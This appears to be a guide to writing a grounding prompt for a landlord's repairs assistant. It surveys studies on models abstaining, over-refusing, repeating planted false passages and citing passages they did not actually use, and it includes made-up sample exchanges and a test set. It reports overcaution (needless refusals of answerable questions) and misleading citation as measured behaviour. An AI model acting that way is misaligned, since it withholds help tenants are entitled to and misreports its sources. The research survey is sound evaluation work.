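| **Answer found** | "My bathroom light has gone and a new bulb didn't help. How long does a repair take?" | "91.2 Lighting. The landlord repairs a failed light within five working days. If it is the only light in a bathroom, the limit is one working day." | "Under section 91.2 of the handbook, the landlord's limit is one working day if it's the only light in the bathroom, and five working days otherwise. If you haven't reported it yet, please phone the repairs office on 01632 960123." |
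| **Near-miss passage** | "I've lost my keys. If I call a locksmith myself, will the landlord pay?" | "92.1 Lost keys. The repairs office can send a locksmith to a tenant who has lost their keys. The tenant pays £60." | "I couldn't find that in the repairs handbook. Section 92.1 gives a £60 charge for a locksmith sent by the repairs office, but doesn't mention one you call yourself. Please ask the office on 01632 960123 before you call anyone." |
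| **Handbook contradicts a common belief** | "My smoke alarm keeps chirping. What size battery do I need to buy?" | "93.4 Smoke alarms. Tenants must not open smoke alarms. The landlord changes the battery within two working days of a report." | "You don't need to buy one. Under section 93.4 of the handbook, the landlord changes the battery within two working days of a report, and tenants must not open the alarm. To report it, please phone the repairs office on 01632 960123." |
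| **Request for an action** | "My bath won't drain. Can you get someone here tomorrow?" | "94.1 Blockages. The landlord clears a blocked bath within three working days." | "I can't arrange a visit. Please phone the repairs office on 01632 960123, report the blocked bath and ask for tomorrow. Under section 94.1 of the handbook, the landlord's limit is three working days, so a visit tomorrow isn't certain." |

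The first reply gives the limits under both the main rule and the exception because the tenant hasn't said whether the bathroom has another light. It doesn't start with a question, since the tenant can easily tell which limit applies.

Sparrow's prompt lacked an example like the locksmith exchange. The passage is about locksmiths, lost keys and who pays, so a model could easily stretch it into "No, you would have to pay". The reply instead gives the related rule and identifies the missing fact. In the full example, the landlord should include two searches with different words before this reply, because the grounding instruction requires a second attempt.

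Many tenants expect to change their own smoke alarm batteries, and a model answering from memory might well recommend a 9-volt one. The correct reply depends on the passage, so this exchange serves the same purpose as Zhou and colleagues' altered examples without teaching the model anything false.

The reply about the bath declines the visit in one short sentence, then tells the tenant what to do and what time limit applies. This example comes last because it combines a refusal with an answer.

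If the assistant starts declining to answer too often, the landlord could add a second locksmith exchange in which the passage does settle who pays. The two exchanges would then differ only in whether the fact is there. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar principle applies in training. When answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, models learned to recognise which dataset a question came from instead of recognising missing evidence.

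Every reply in the four exchanges also happens to contain the telephone number, so a model could start adding it to everything, including its reply to "thanks". A fifth exchange in which the tenant says thank you and the assistant replies "You're welcome" without searching could prevent this.

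## When the sources do not contain the answer

The locksmith exchange shows the assistant how to reply when a passage is related to the question but doesn't answer it. The tenant's question about an electricity refund will test whether the assistant follows that example. A search that ranks passages by similarity returns its closest matches even when nothing in the handbook answers the question. For the refund question, it might return the rule on boiler repairs and a paragraph about service charges. The prompt tells the model to reply that it couldn't find the answer. Researchers measured how often models abstain when the sources don't contain the answer and found rates from under 1% to 100%.

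### One rule among eight

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found some of the lowest refusal rates. Its 983 test items came from 491 questions, mostly from company logs in China, on subjects such as energy, medicine and law. Each item had a question, retrieved documents and an instruction with about eight requirements on matters such as role, format, tone and the use of evidence. In 227 items, the documents were on topic but lacked the information needed to answer the question. Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused only 6.6% of these, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 13 models, refused 42.7%. Reasoning helped in at least one model family, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary version.

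Some instructions included explicit rules about evidence, such as reporting missing information or pointing out contradictions, and others had none. With these rules, all 13 models were significantly better at recognising that documents contradicted each other, but only two were significantly better at refusing to answer. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas a refusal requires the model to assess whether the evidence is sufficient and to keep it separate from information learned in training.

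This is less discouraging for the landlord because the comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the rules at random, so the items with rules may have been harder. With only 157 items with rules and 69 without, a refusal rate of about 25% has to change by roughly 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. The category also includes rules about citation and the choice of sources, so some of the 157 instructions may not have mentioned missing information. All 13 models date from 2025. Even so, a model that refused whenever it had such rules, and never otherwise, would have scored about 70%, and none of the models came close to that.

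In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a more controlled test, changing only the instruction. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. In one example, an applicant asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course needs and whether an average of 70% is enough. When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%.

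Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. With a stricter judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, they were 2% and 9%. There were only 30 cases, all written by one author, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The remaining errors were harder to see, because the models mostly made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, when the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a reply gave 6.5 as the score needed. The stricter judge found an unsupported addition in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama. Similarly, if the handbook gives a limit of five working days for most repairs, a model could tell a tenant with an unusual repair that the limit is five working days.

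One reason the instruction worked so much better here may be that it had little competition. On Miao and colleagues' items with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. They treat this as a separate weakness in handling requirements together, but multiplication predicts most of it. If a model has an 83.8% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, and the chances are independent, it meets all eight with probability

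0.838⁸ ≈ 0.24.

The landlord's instruction has many more than eight clauses. Most apply only in particular situations, but each one that applies is another the model can miss.

### Off-topic passages and near misses

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The questions were about well-known people and places. The prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages and to reply "Not enough information" if they did not contain the answer. When the passages were true but about something else, the model abstained in all 147 runs of 37 different questions.

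Chen, Hua and Xiao reported nearly the opposite in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, also published in September 2026. They told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient passages, the models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters) of the time. Size explains only part of this range, since Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7%.

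The obvious explanation is that a model can easily reject off-topic text, but not text that is on topic and lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about an award the film won in 2019 replaces the second one, the evidence still names the right film and director and contains a year, but it no longer says when he was born.

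Off-topic text is much easier to reject than text about the question's subject, even with a simple word count. Chen and colleagues measured what share of a question's words appeared in the passage, and scored how well this separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The score was 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage. Fasolino's model could therefore have rejected the off-topic passages by word overlap alone, without judging the evidence.

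But a more direct test contradicts the explanation. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* gave three small models five passages that a search had ranked highly for the question but that did not contain the answer. These passages are also near misses, yet models told to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, they still answered under 4% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

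Llama 3.1 8B took part in three of these studies, which makes a rough comparison possible. It answered none of the questions with off-topic passages, at most 0.9% with highly ranked passages that lacked the answer, and 6% of the missing parts when the material covered other parts of the question. The rate does rise as the text gets closer to the answer, but it stays far below 40%. The tests also differed in how much support they left in place and in how the model could abstain:

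| Study | What the passages contained | How the model could abstain | Unanswerable questions answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fasolino** | True statements about other subjects | A set phrase | 0% |
| ***Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*** | Highly ranked passages, with all the support removed | A compulsory field: "answer" or "abstain" | 0% to 1% |
| **Mohammadi** | Short material, often covering other parts of the question | A plain statement about the missing part | 0% and 6% |
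| **Chen and colleagues** | Related passages, often with part of the support left in | The word "unanswerable" | 40.0% to 99.3% |
| **Miao and colleagues** | Documents on the topic, without enough information | Any clear refusal, with explicit rules in about 70% of items | 57.3% to 93.4% |

The compulsory field may matter a great deal because it made the models begin every reply with an explicit choice. The field was there even when the instruction didn't mention abstaining, which could explain why the models rarely answered in that condition either. A landlord could have the model fill in a similar field first and have the harness remove it before the tenant sees the reply.

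Partial support probably matters too. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* removed every supporting passage in its missing-answer condition, while Chen and colleagues often removed one and kept the rest. A model that has the director's name needs only one more fact, and it may supply it from memory or take a date from the wrong passage. None of these studies varied both the format and the amount of support, so they don't show which mattered more. In the refund question, the boiler rule is related to the tenant's problem but supplies no part of the answer, so it should be an easier case than a page that says the landlord refunds "some costs" after a heating failure.

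### Long searches and other kinds of flaw

Retrieved passages that are related to a question but don't fully answer it can do more harm than no passages. According to Chen and colleagues, Joren and others (2025) found that the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without any context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Joren and others call a context sufficient if a diligent reader could answer from it alone, so one that covers only part of what is needed is insufficient. A related passage seems to make a model more likely to answer, even if it contains nothing the model can use.

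Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on search results, and it gave false answers in 54.3% of cases. They divided the Wikipedia pages from a keyword search into batches and gave the model one batch at a time until it produced an answer. The rate may be somewhat too high, because they assumed a batch lacked the answer if it lacked the relevant page, and another page may have stated the same fact.

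In their study, adding two to eight examples, half of them with a missing answer, brought no significant improvement, so the locksmith exchange may not be enough on its own for the repairs assistant. The model's final scores were also considerably lower when it went through an average of 3.8 batches without the answer before reaching the right one, rather than fewer than 0.5, because each extra batch was another chance to answer too soon. The landlord's instruction to search again adds the same risk, since the second search may return more pages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a second search can also find the right page.

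Muhamed and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. For each version of RefusalBench, they took 100 questions that leading models could answer and had four models damage the question or its passages in one of 176 ways. They kept an item only if all four models approved it. Mild flaws left the question answerable, while medium and severe flaws called for a refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of correct refusals with a single passage, at 73.0%. With ten passages, its rate was 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, so these figures understate how often the models declined to answer. The ten-passage test also used different source questions, so the number of passages may not explain the whole drop.

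Missing information was the easiest flaw for models to catch in the single-passage test, with scores from 76% to 98%. Those scores are probably inflated, because the models tended to report other flaws as missing information. Still, the refund question is a clear case of missing information, so it should be among the easier ones for the assistant when the prompt contains one or two passages.

### Correct answers lost to caution

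An instruction to abstain also removes some answers that the passages support. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, the instruction lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3% when all five passages were good. Of the 378 answers that disappeared, 54.2% had been wrong. The other 45.8% had been right, which is about one correct answer lost for every 17 questions. A landlord would probably accept this, since a wrong answer about money or safety is worse than a call to the repairs office.

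Whether it is a good exchange depends on how often tenants ask about things the handbook doesn't cover. In Chen and colleagues' test, Phi-4 answered the fewest questions with insufficient passages, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions whose passages were sufficient. Zephyr 7B answered 82.7% of the questions with insufficient passages and refused only 3.0% of the others. Suppose the handbook lacks the answer to ten of every hundred questions:

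| | Unsupported answers | Needless refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-4** | 4 | about 16 | 6 |
| **Zephyr 7B** | about 8 | about 3 | about 2 |

With Phi-4, most tenants who read "I couldn't find that in the repairs handbook" would have asked about something that is in both the handbook and the retrieved passages. They would soon learn to ignore the assistant and phone the office. With Zephyr, tenants would get twice as many unsupported answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the supported ones.

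Muhamed and colleagues found the same trade-off among larger models. In the single-passage test, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused. For o4-mini, the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. Across the models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so a model that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other. However, the questions that models should have answered all contained a mild flaw, so GPT-4o would presumably refuse far fewer ordinary questions.

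More capable models seem less likely to withhold answers that the sources contain when they are instructed to be cautious. In Mohammadi's test, Llama 3.1 8B withheld 7% of the parts its sources covered once it had the instruction, and Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld none.

A model that strictly obeys an instruction to answer only from the sources can also withhold answers it already knows. Fasolino's model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs with no passages and 77.6% with retrieved ones. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but with retrieved passages that didn't help, it replied that there was not enough information. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt without passages told the model to use its own knowledge, but the model clearly knew some answers that it withheld under the stricter instruction.

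This finding matters less for a landlord. Fasolino asked about famous people and buildings, and a model can answer those questions from its training far better than questions about one landlord's rules. Ignoring the handbook would mostly make the assistant less accurate. The landlord loses answers mainly when the handbook has the rule but the search misses it, because a model that follows the instruction will then reply that it couldn't find the rule. Better search will recover more of these answers than a looser instruction would.

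The landlord can also add the missing information to the handbook. If several tenants ask about refunds, it could add a line such as "The repairs office decides whether to refund electricity after a heating failure". The search can then retrieve that line, and the assistant can answer from it instead of having to recognise that the answer is missing.

### Inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which a model settles on answering. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer, passages that lacked the answer, and chains of facts with a supporting document missing. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best word for starting an answer with the best word for starting an abstention:

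margin = (score of the best answering word) − (score of the best abstaining word)

If the margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. This agreed with what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question would have the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models detected a problem with many of these questions but still leaned towards answering them.

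To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of a model an adjustable gate that could weaken its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates to open, and another pushed them to close. They classified parts as promoting abstention if their gates stayed shut in the first run, and as promoting answering if their gates stayed open in the second. Together these made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's parts.

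The parts of the model that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards an answer. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining parts even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers. If larger models work the same way, this would help explain why an instruction to abstain often fails even when a model can partly detect that the sources lack the answer. The compulsory "answer" or "abstain" field might help by making the model state its choice explicitly, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test that.

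Models also have trouble detecting that the answer is missing, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as one of control rather than knowledge. The margin was least informative, at 64%, for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable from the passage. A small model may have little signal that such questions are unanswerable.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also had difficulty with detection. Chen and colleagues asked it whether a set of passages was sufficient to answer a question. Each sufficient set had an insufficient counterpart, and GPT-6 Luna gave both the same verdict, and so got one wrong, in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. It didn't have to answer the questions, so the test doesn't show how often it would abstain.

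The model did worst on questions about invented news events, which it could not have remembered. The insufficient sets for these questions lacked an article needed for the answer, but the remaining articles were still about the right story. A landlord's handbook is similar, because its rules are unfamiliar to the model and its pages all cover the same few subjects. If the model treats a page about heating failures as enough to answer the refund question, a firmer instruction to abstain is unlikely to help.

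## When the sources are wrong or the citation does not support the claim

A well-worded prompt doesn't fix a mistake in the handbook. Suppose whoever typed the page on boilers left out a decimal point, so the instruction for tenants with low pressure is to top it up to 15 bar instead of 1.5. Household boilers normally run at 1 to 2 bar. An assistant that answers only from the handbook will probably repeat the 15 bar figure and cite its section.

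A reply can also cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. The assistant might write "Under section 4.2 of the handbook, the landlord will refund your electricity", although section 4.2 only gives the time limit for boiler repairs.

### One false passage among five

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, published in August 2026, tested what small models do with a false passage. It used Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles. The same questions appeared under four conditions, always with five passages:

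| Condition | The five passages | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Supportive** | Passages that support the right answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| **Degraded** | Three places with supporting passages and two with highly ranked passages that lack the answer | Answer |
| **Missing** | Five highly ranked passages that lack the answer | Abstain |
| **Misleading** | One passage altered to support a wrong answer and four that lack the answer | Abstain |

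To make a misleading passage, a program replaced the right answer with something of the same type, such as another person or another year. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's but kept the detail that the singer was born in New Orleans in 1942. The program found a usable replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

The study compared five policies for deciding when to abstain. Three used only a prompt. The baseline told the model to answer only from the passages, the second added an instruction to abstain if they did not contain enough information, and the third also asked the model to reason about this step by step. The other two policies compared the answer with the model's own knowledge. These are the averages across models and datasets:

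| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Refused questions it could answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only from the passages** | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| **Abstain if they are insufficient** | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| **Reason first, then decide** | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| **Compare with the model's own answer** | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
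| **Check whether a passage contradicts the model's own answer** | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers the questions each model answered correctly from supportive passages under the second policy, so that policy scores zero there.

When the answer was missing, models told to abstain almost always did. When given a misleading passage, they answered between 13.6% of questions (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions). Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct.

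In a sense the models followed the prompt, which was to judge whether the passages contained enough information to answer. A passage that names Anne Archer as the singer contains enough. Step-by-step reasoning helped little because the models were still reasoning about whether the information was sufficient.

The models did better on HotpotQA, perhaps because changing one fact there often breaks its link to the other facts in the question. In Natural Questions, replacing the cricket team that won a final with another team still gives a plausible answer. An error in a repairs handbook is more like the cricket example, since a wrong phone number or time limit rarely contradicts anything else on the page.

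A manual check of 200 altered passages found 26 that made little sense, including one in which a brewery had replaced the Dutch Empire. These passages don't explain the result, because the models answered slightly more often when the analysis left them out. The models' small size is a more serious limitation. The study cites earlier work by Xie and others (2024), in which much larger models also readily accepted coherent false evidence, but that work did not test whether the larger models would abstain.

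The misleading condition also had no true passage to contradict the false one. Explicit rules about evidence helped the models in EnterpriseRAG recognise documents that disagreed, so the repairs assistant is more likely to notice a wrong pressure if another page of the handbook gives the right one. If only one page mentions the pressure, the assistant can't detect the error from the passages.

### The model's own knowledge as a check

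A current chat model has probably been trained on enough text about boilers to identify 15 bar as wrong. The landlord has instructed it not to use that knowledge, which protects tenants from invented time limits but also removes the system's only way to detect the missing decimal point.

The last two policies in the study restored this knowledge as a veto. The model could use it to reject an answer from the passages, but not to supply a different one. The first version works like this:

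1. The model answers from the passages, with permission to abstain.
2. The model answers the same question without any passages and rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. If the model abstained in step 2 or its confidence was below 50, the program keeps the result of step 1.
4. If the model was more confident and the two answers agree closely in wording, the program keeps the answer from the passages. If they differ, it abstains.

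The second version uses a separate model, instead of a comparison of wording, to judge whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. This saved many answers that were right but worded differently. It fails when the model's memory and the false passage give the same wrong answer.

With both versions, the models caught most of the false passages but also refused many questions when the passage was good. Suppose retrieval returns a false passage for 20 of every 1,000 questions and good ones for the rest. By the averages in the table, adding the first version to the instruction to abstain would prevent about six answers based on false passages and remove about 450 based on good ones. Some of those 450 would have been wrong anyway, but with the first version the models refused half the questions they could answer correctly.

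The check blocked so many good answers partly because these models, without passages, answered only 12.0% of the questions in the misleading set correctly. A veto from a model that is usually wrong will mostly block good answers. The veto has almost no effect when a model usually abstains without passages. Phi did so on 95% of HotpotQA questions, so its results hardly changed.

A larger model would contain more information about singers and boilers, but still not the landlord's rules, and it might be confidently wrong about them. If its default answer was that tenants change their own smoke alarm batteries, that answer would conflict with a handbook that forbids this, and the model would abstain. The veto would then discard the answers for which the tenant most needs the handbook.

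Knowledge from training also goes out of date, so a model can dismiss a true source as easily as a false one. Columbia Journalism Review reports that when the search engine Perplexity was asked about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, it denied that the capture had happened. It stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and suggested that reports to the contrary came from misinformation.

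For the landlord, the best compromise is probably a narrow veto. The model has useful knowledge about gas, water and electricity, which work the same way in every building, and errors about them can hurt someone. It has no useful knowledge of opening hours, charges or time limits. The landlord could therefore add this to the grounding instruction:

> If a passage gives advice about gas, water, electricity or heating that seems dangerous or physically impossible, do not repeat it or replace it with your own figure. Tell the tenant that the handbook may contain an error and refer them to the repairs office.

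The study did not test such a limited exception, but it cites Su and others (2024), who found that prompts encouraging scepticism helped capable models resist passages written to deceive them. The benefit depended on how well the model could reason. The landlord's handbook is less exposed to such passages than the open web because only staff can edit it. If the search also covered tenants' messages or a public forum, anyone could plant one.

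Even with the exception, the old Saturday opening hours would get through, so a named member of staff should still review the handbook.

### A citation that supports a claim and a citation that caused it

When the assistant writes "Under section 4.2 of the handbook, the landlord's limit is 24 hours", a tenant can check whether section 4.2 supports the claim but cannot tell whether the model took the figure from there.

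Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, with one document that says the capital is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already learned the answer in training, it might cite the same document because the words match, which they call post-rationalisation. It might also cite the nightlife document, because that contains the word "Berlin" too.

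In the first two cases, the reader sees the same answer and citation. To tell the cases apart, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a document that did not support the answer, and asked the question again. When Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was on topic but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random.

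In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control. They gave Qwen2.5 7B five passages and told it to answer only from them, to end every sentence with one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. They then took four consecutive words from a cited sentence, added them to another passage, and ran the same prompt again.

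In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The control shows how much of this the planted words caused:

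effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Without the subtraction, the results can be very misleading. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the original answer already cited for another sentence. The original answer therefore cited this passage in 100% of cases. The new answer cited it at least once in 79% to 90% of cases, so planting the words had not increased the rate. Taken alone, the 79% to 90% rate would look like strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

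In the main variant, the original answer did not cite the passage for that sentence, so the control rate was zero. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Across the three Wikipedia sets, that was 145 of 1,123 sentences, about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly. None did detectably better, though the test could have missed a small improvement.

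These figures don't measure exactly how many citations are unfaithful. The altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, since a model that answers from memory may keep citing the original passage. Still, it does show that four matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, at least by a small model.

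For the tenant, whether the cited section supports the answer matters more than whether the model used that section. If section 4.2 gives a limit of 24 hours, the tenant has the right information wherever the model got it. The difference becomes important when the landlord changes the limit to 48 hours, because a model that had been answering from memory might keep writing "24 hours" and citing section 4.2, even though its earlier replies all looked grounded. The landlord can check for this in advance by changing the figure in a test copy of the handbook and seeing whether the answer changes.

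### Scoring answers against a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, measures whether a supplied document supports a model's answer, with no search involved. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives a model a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The tasks include summarizing and answering questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

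Judge models then grade the reply in two steps. They first check whether it adequately addresses the request, and give it no credit if it doesn't. This stops a model from earning a high score with replies that are safe but useless, such as "The handbook discusses boilers." They then check whether the document supports everything in the reply that needs support, and a single invented detail makes the whole reply fail. The original version averaged the scores of judges from three developers, because a model may give higher scores to text like its own.

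The benchmark treats the document as correct. A reply that told a tenant to set the boiler to 15 bar would pass both steps if the document gave that figure. A high score therefore means that a model reads and reports a document well, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a false document or a search that returned the wrong page.

### How well deployed products do

Products that answer from sources face all these problems at once. Their makers mostly don't publish the prompts, and a wrong answer may come from the search, the model or the sources, so their error rates can't be used to judge how well a particular instruction works. The rates are still a useful guide to what a landlord can expect, because they show what large companies have achieved with the whole system.

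By 2024, companies were selling legal research tools that they advertised as largely free of invented material. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on just over 200 legal questions and read the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without any sources.

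The tools failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two legal tools. For more than 60% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or gave no proper source.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using a standard that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but it only described the overturned standard. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool returned a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the search returned it because one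 of the parties was named William Luther.

These answers are harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer has to open the source, read it and know whether it still applies. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages describe older versions, but a link to a real document is still weak evidence that the document supports the claim.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a simpler task in March 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Nolan's *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (2025) reports that the tools were wrong more than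 60% of the time across 1,600 queries.

The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools invented web addresses or cited copies of an article on other sites. The test shows how badly products from early 2025 identified sources, but not how often their ordinary answers lacked support.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above search results. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the pages its overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

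| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported, directly or in broader terms** | 89.0% | An overview says that Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, and a cited page confirms it. |
| **No cited page mentions the claim** | 7.0% | An overview says that AXS sells Coachella tickets, but the cited pages name other sellers. |
| **A cited page contradicts the claim** | 2.7% | An overview says that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page says that it only loops around it. |
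| **The cited pages disagree** | 1.4% | An overview dates a film to 2024, but one cited page says 2023. |

The figure of 11.0% may be too high because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the page. But the figure may be too low because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page.

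Another study of the same product, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), reported a much worse figure. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from a collection for testing AI systems. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

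Health as a subject doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their 74 health overviews. Their questions were short popular searches, while those in the later study averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case. The grading differed too. Agnoli and colleagues checked statements with a smaller, stricter model, then corrected for its strictness because it had rejected many statements that people accepted. An error rate for a product with citations therefore means little unless readers know which questions were asked and how the answers were checked.

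Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews whose sources supported more of their statements were not measurably more or less accurate. Overviews without sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with sources scored 39.2%. Google's model may have written much of the advice from memory and added citations afterwards, or the sources may have been incomplete or out of date. The results don't show which. Either way, a parent could not have found better medical advice by choosing an overview with citations.

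## Testing the prompt

Published error rates depend heavily on the questions and the grading, so the landlord has to test its own repairs assistant before release, using its handbook and the kinds of messages its tenants send.

### The test set

Each test needs a tenant's message, the passages the model will receive, and a note of what a good reply must and must not contain. Most tests should use saved passages instead of running a search, so that the landlord can rule out the search as the cause of a wrong answer. A smaller set should run the real search, because tenants will use the whole system.

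| Kind of test | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | "How soon will you fix my boiler?", with the 24-hour rule | Gives the limit and cites section 4.2 |
| **Near-miss passage** | "Will the landlord refund my electricity?", with the 24-hour rule | Says that it couldn't find the answer |
| **Empty search** | "Can I put up a satellite dish?", with no passages | Says the same, after a second search |
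| **False passage, harmless** | The boiler question, with the limit changed to 48 hours | Gives 48 hours |
| **False passage, dangerous** | "What pressure should my boiler be?", with the figure of 15 bar | Doesn't repeat the figure, and refers the tenant to the repairs office |
| **Action request** | "Send a plumber at nine" | Says that it can't, and gives the telephone number |
| **Long or insistent conversation** | Twenty messages, or a tenant who keeps asking for the plumber | Keeps every rule in every reply |

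If the model answers "24 hours" when the passage gives 48, it isn't answering from the handbook. The out-of-date Saturday opening hours need no test, since the model has no way to detect that they have changed.

The choice of requests can greatly change the result. In the experiment without tools or a capability statement, the four small models Tang and colleagues tested failed on 51.7% of the requests written from templates, 26.2% of those adapted from commands to voice assistants, and 12.0% of those from a customer support collection. The models did worst on requests to remember something for next time, and almost all of these came from the templates. The landlord should take test messages from old emails and call notes where it can, and report each kind of test separately.

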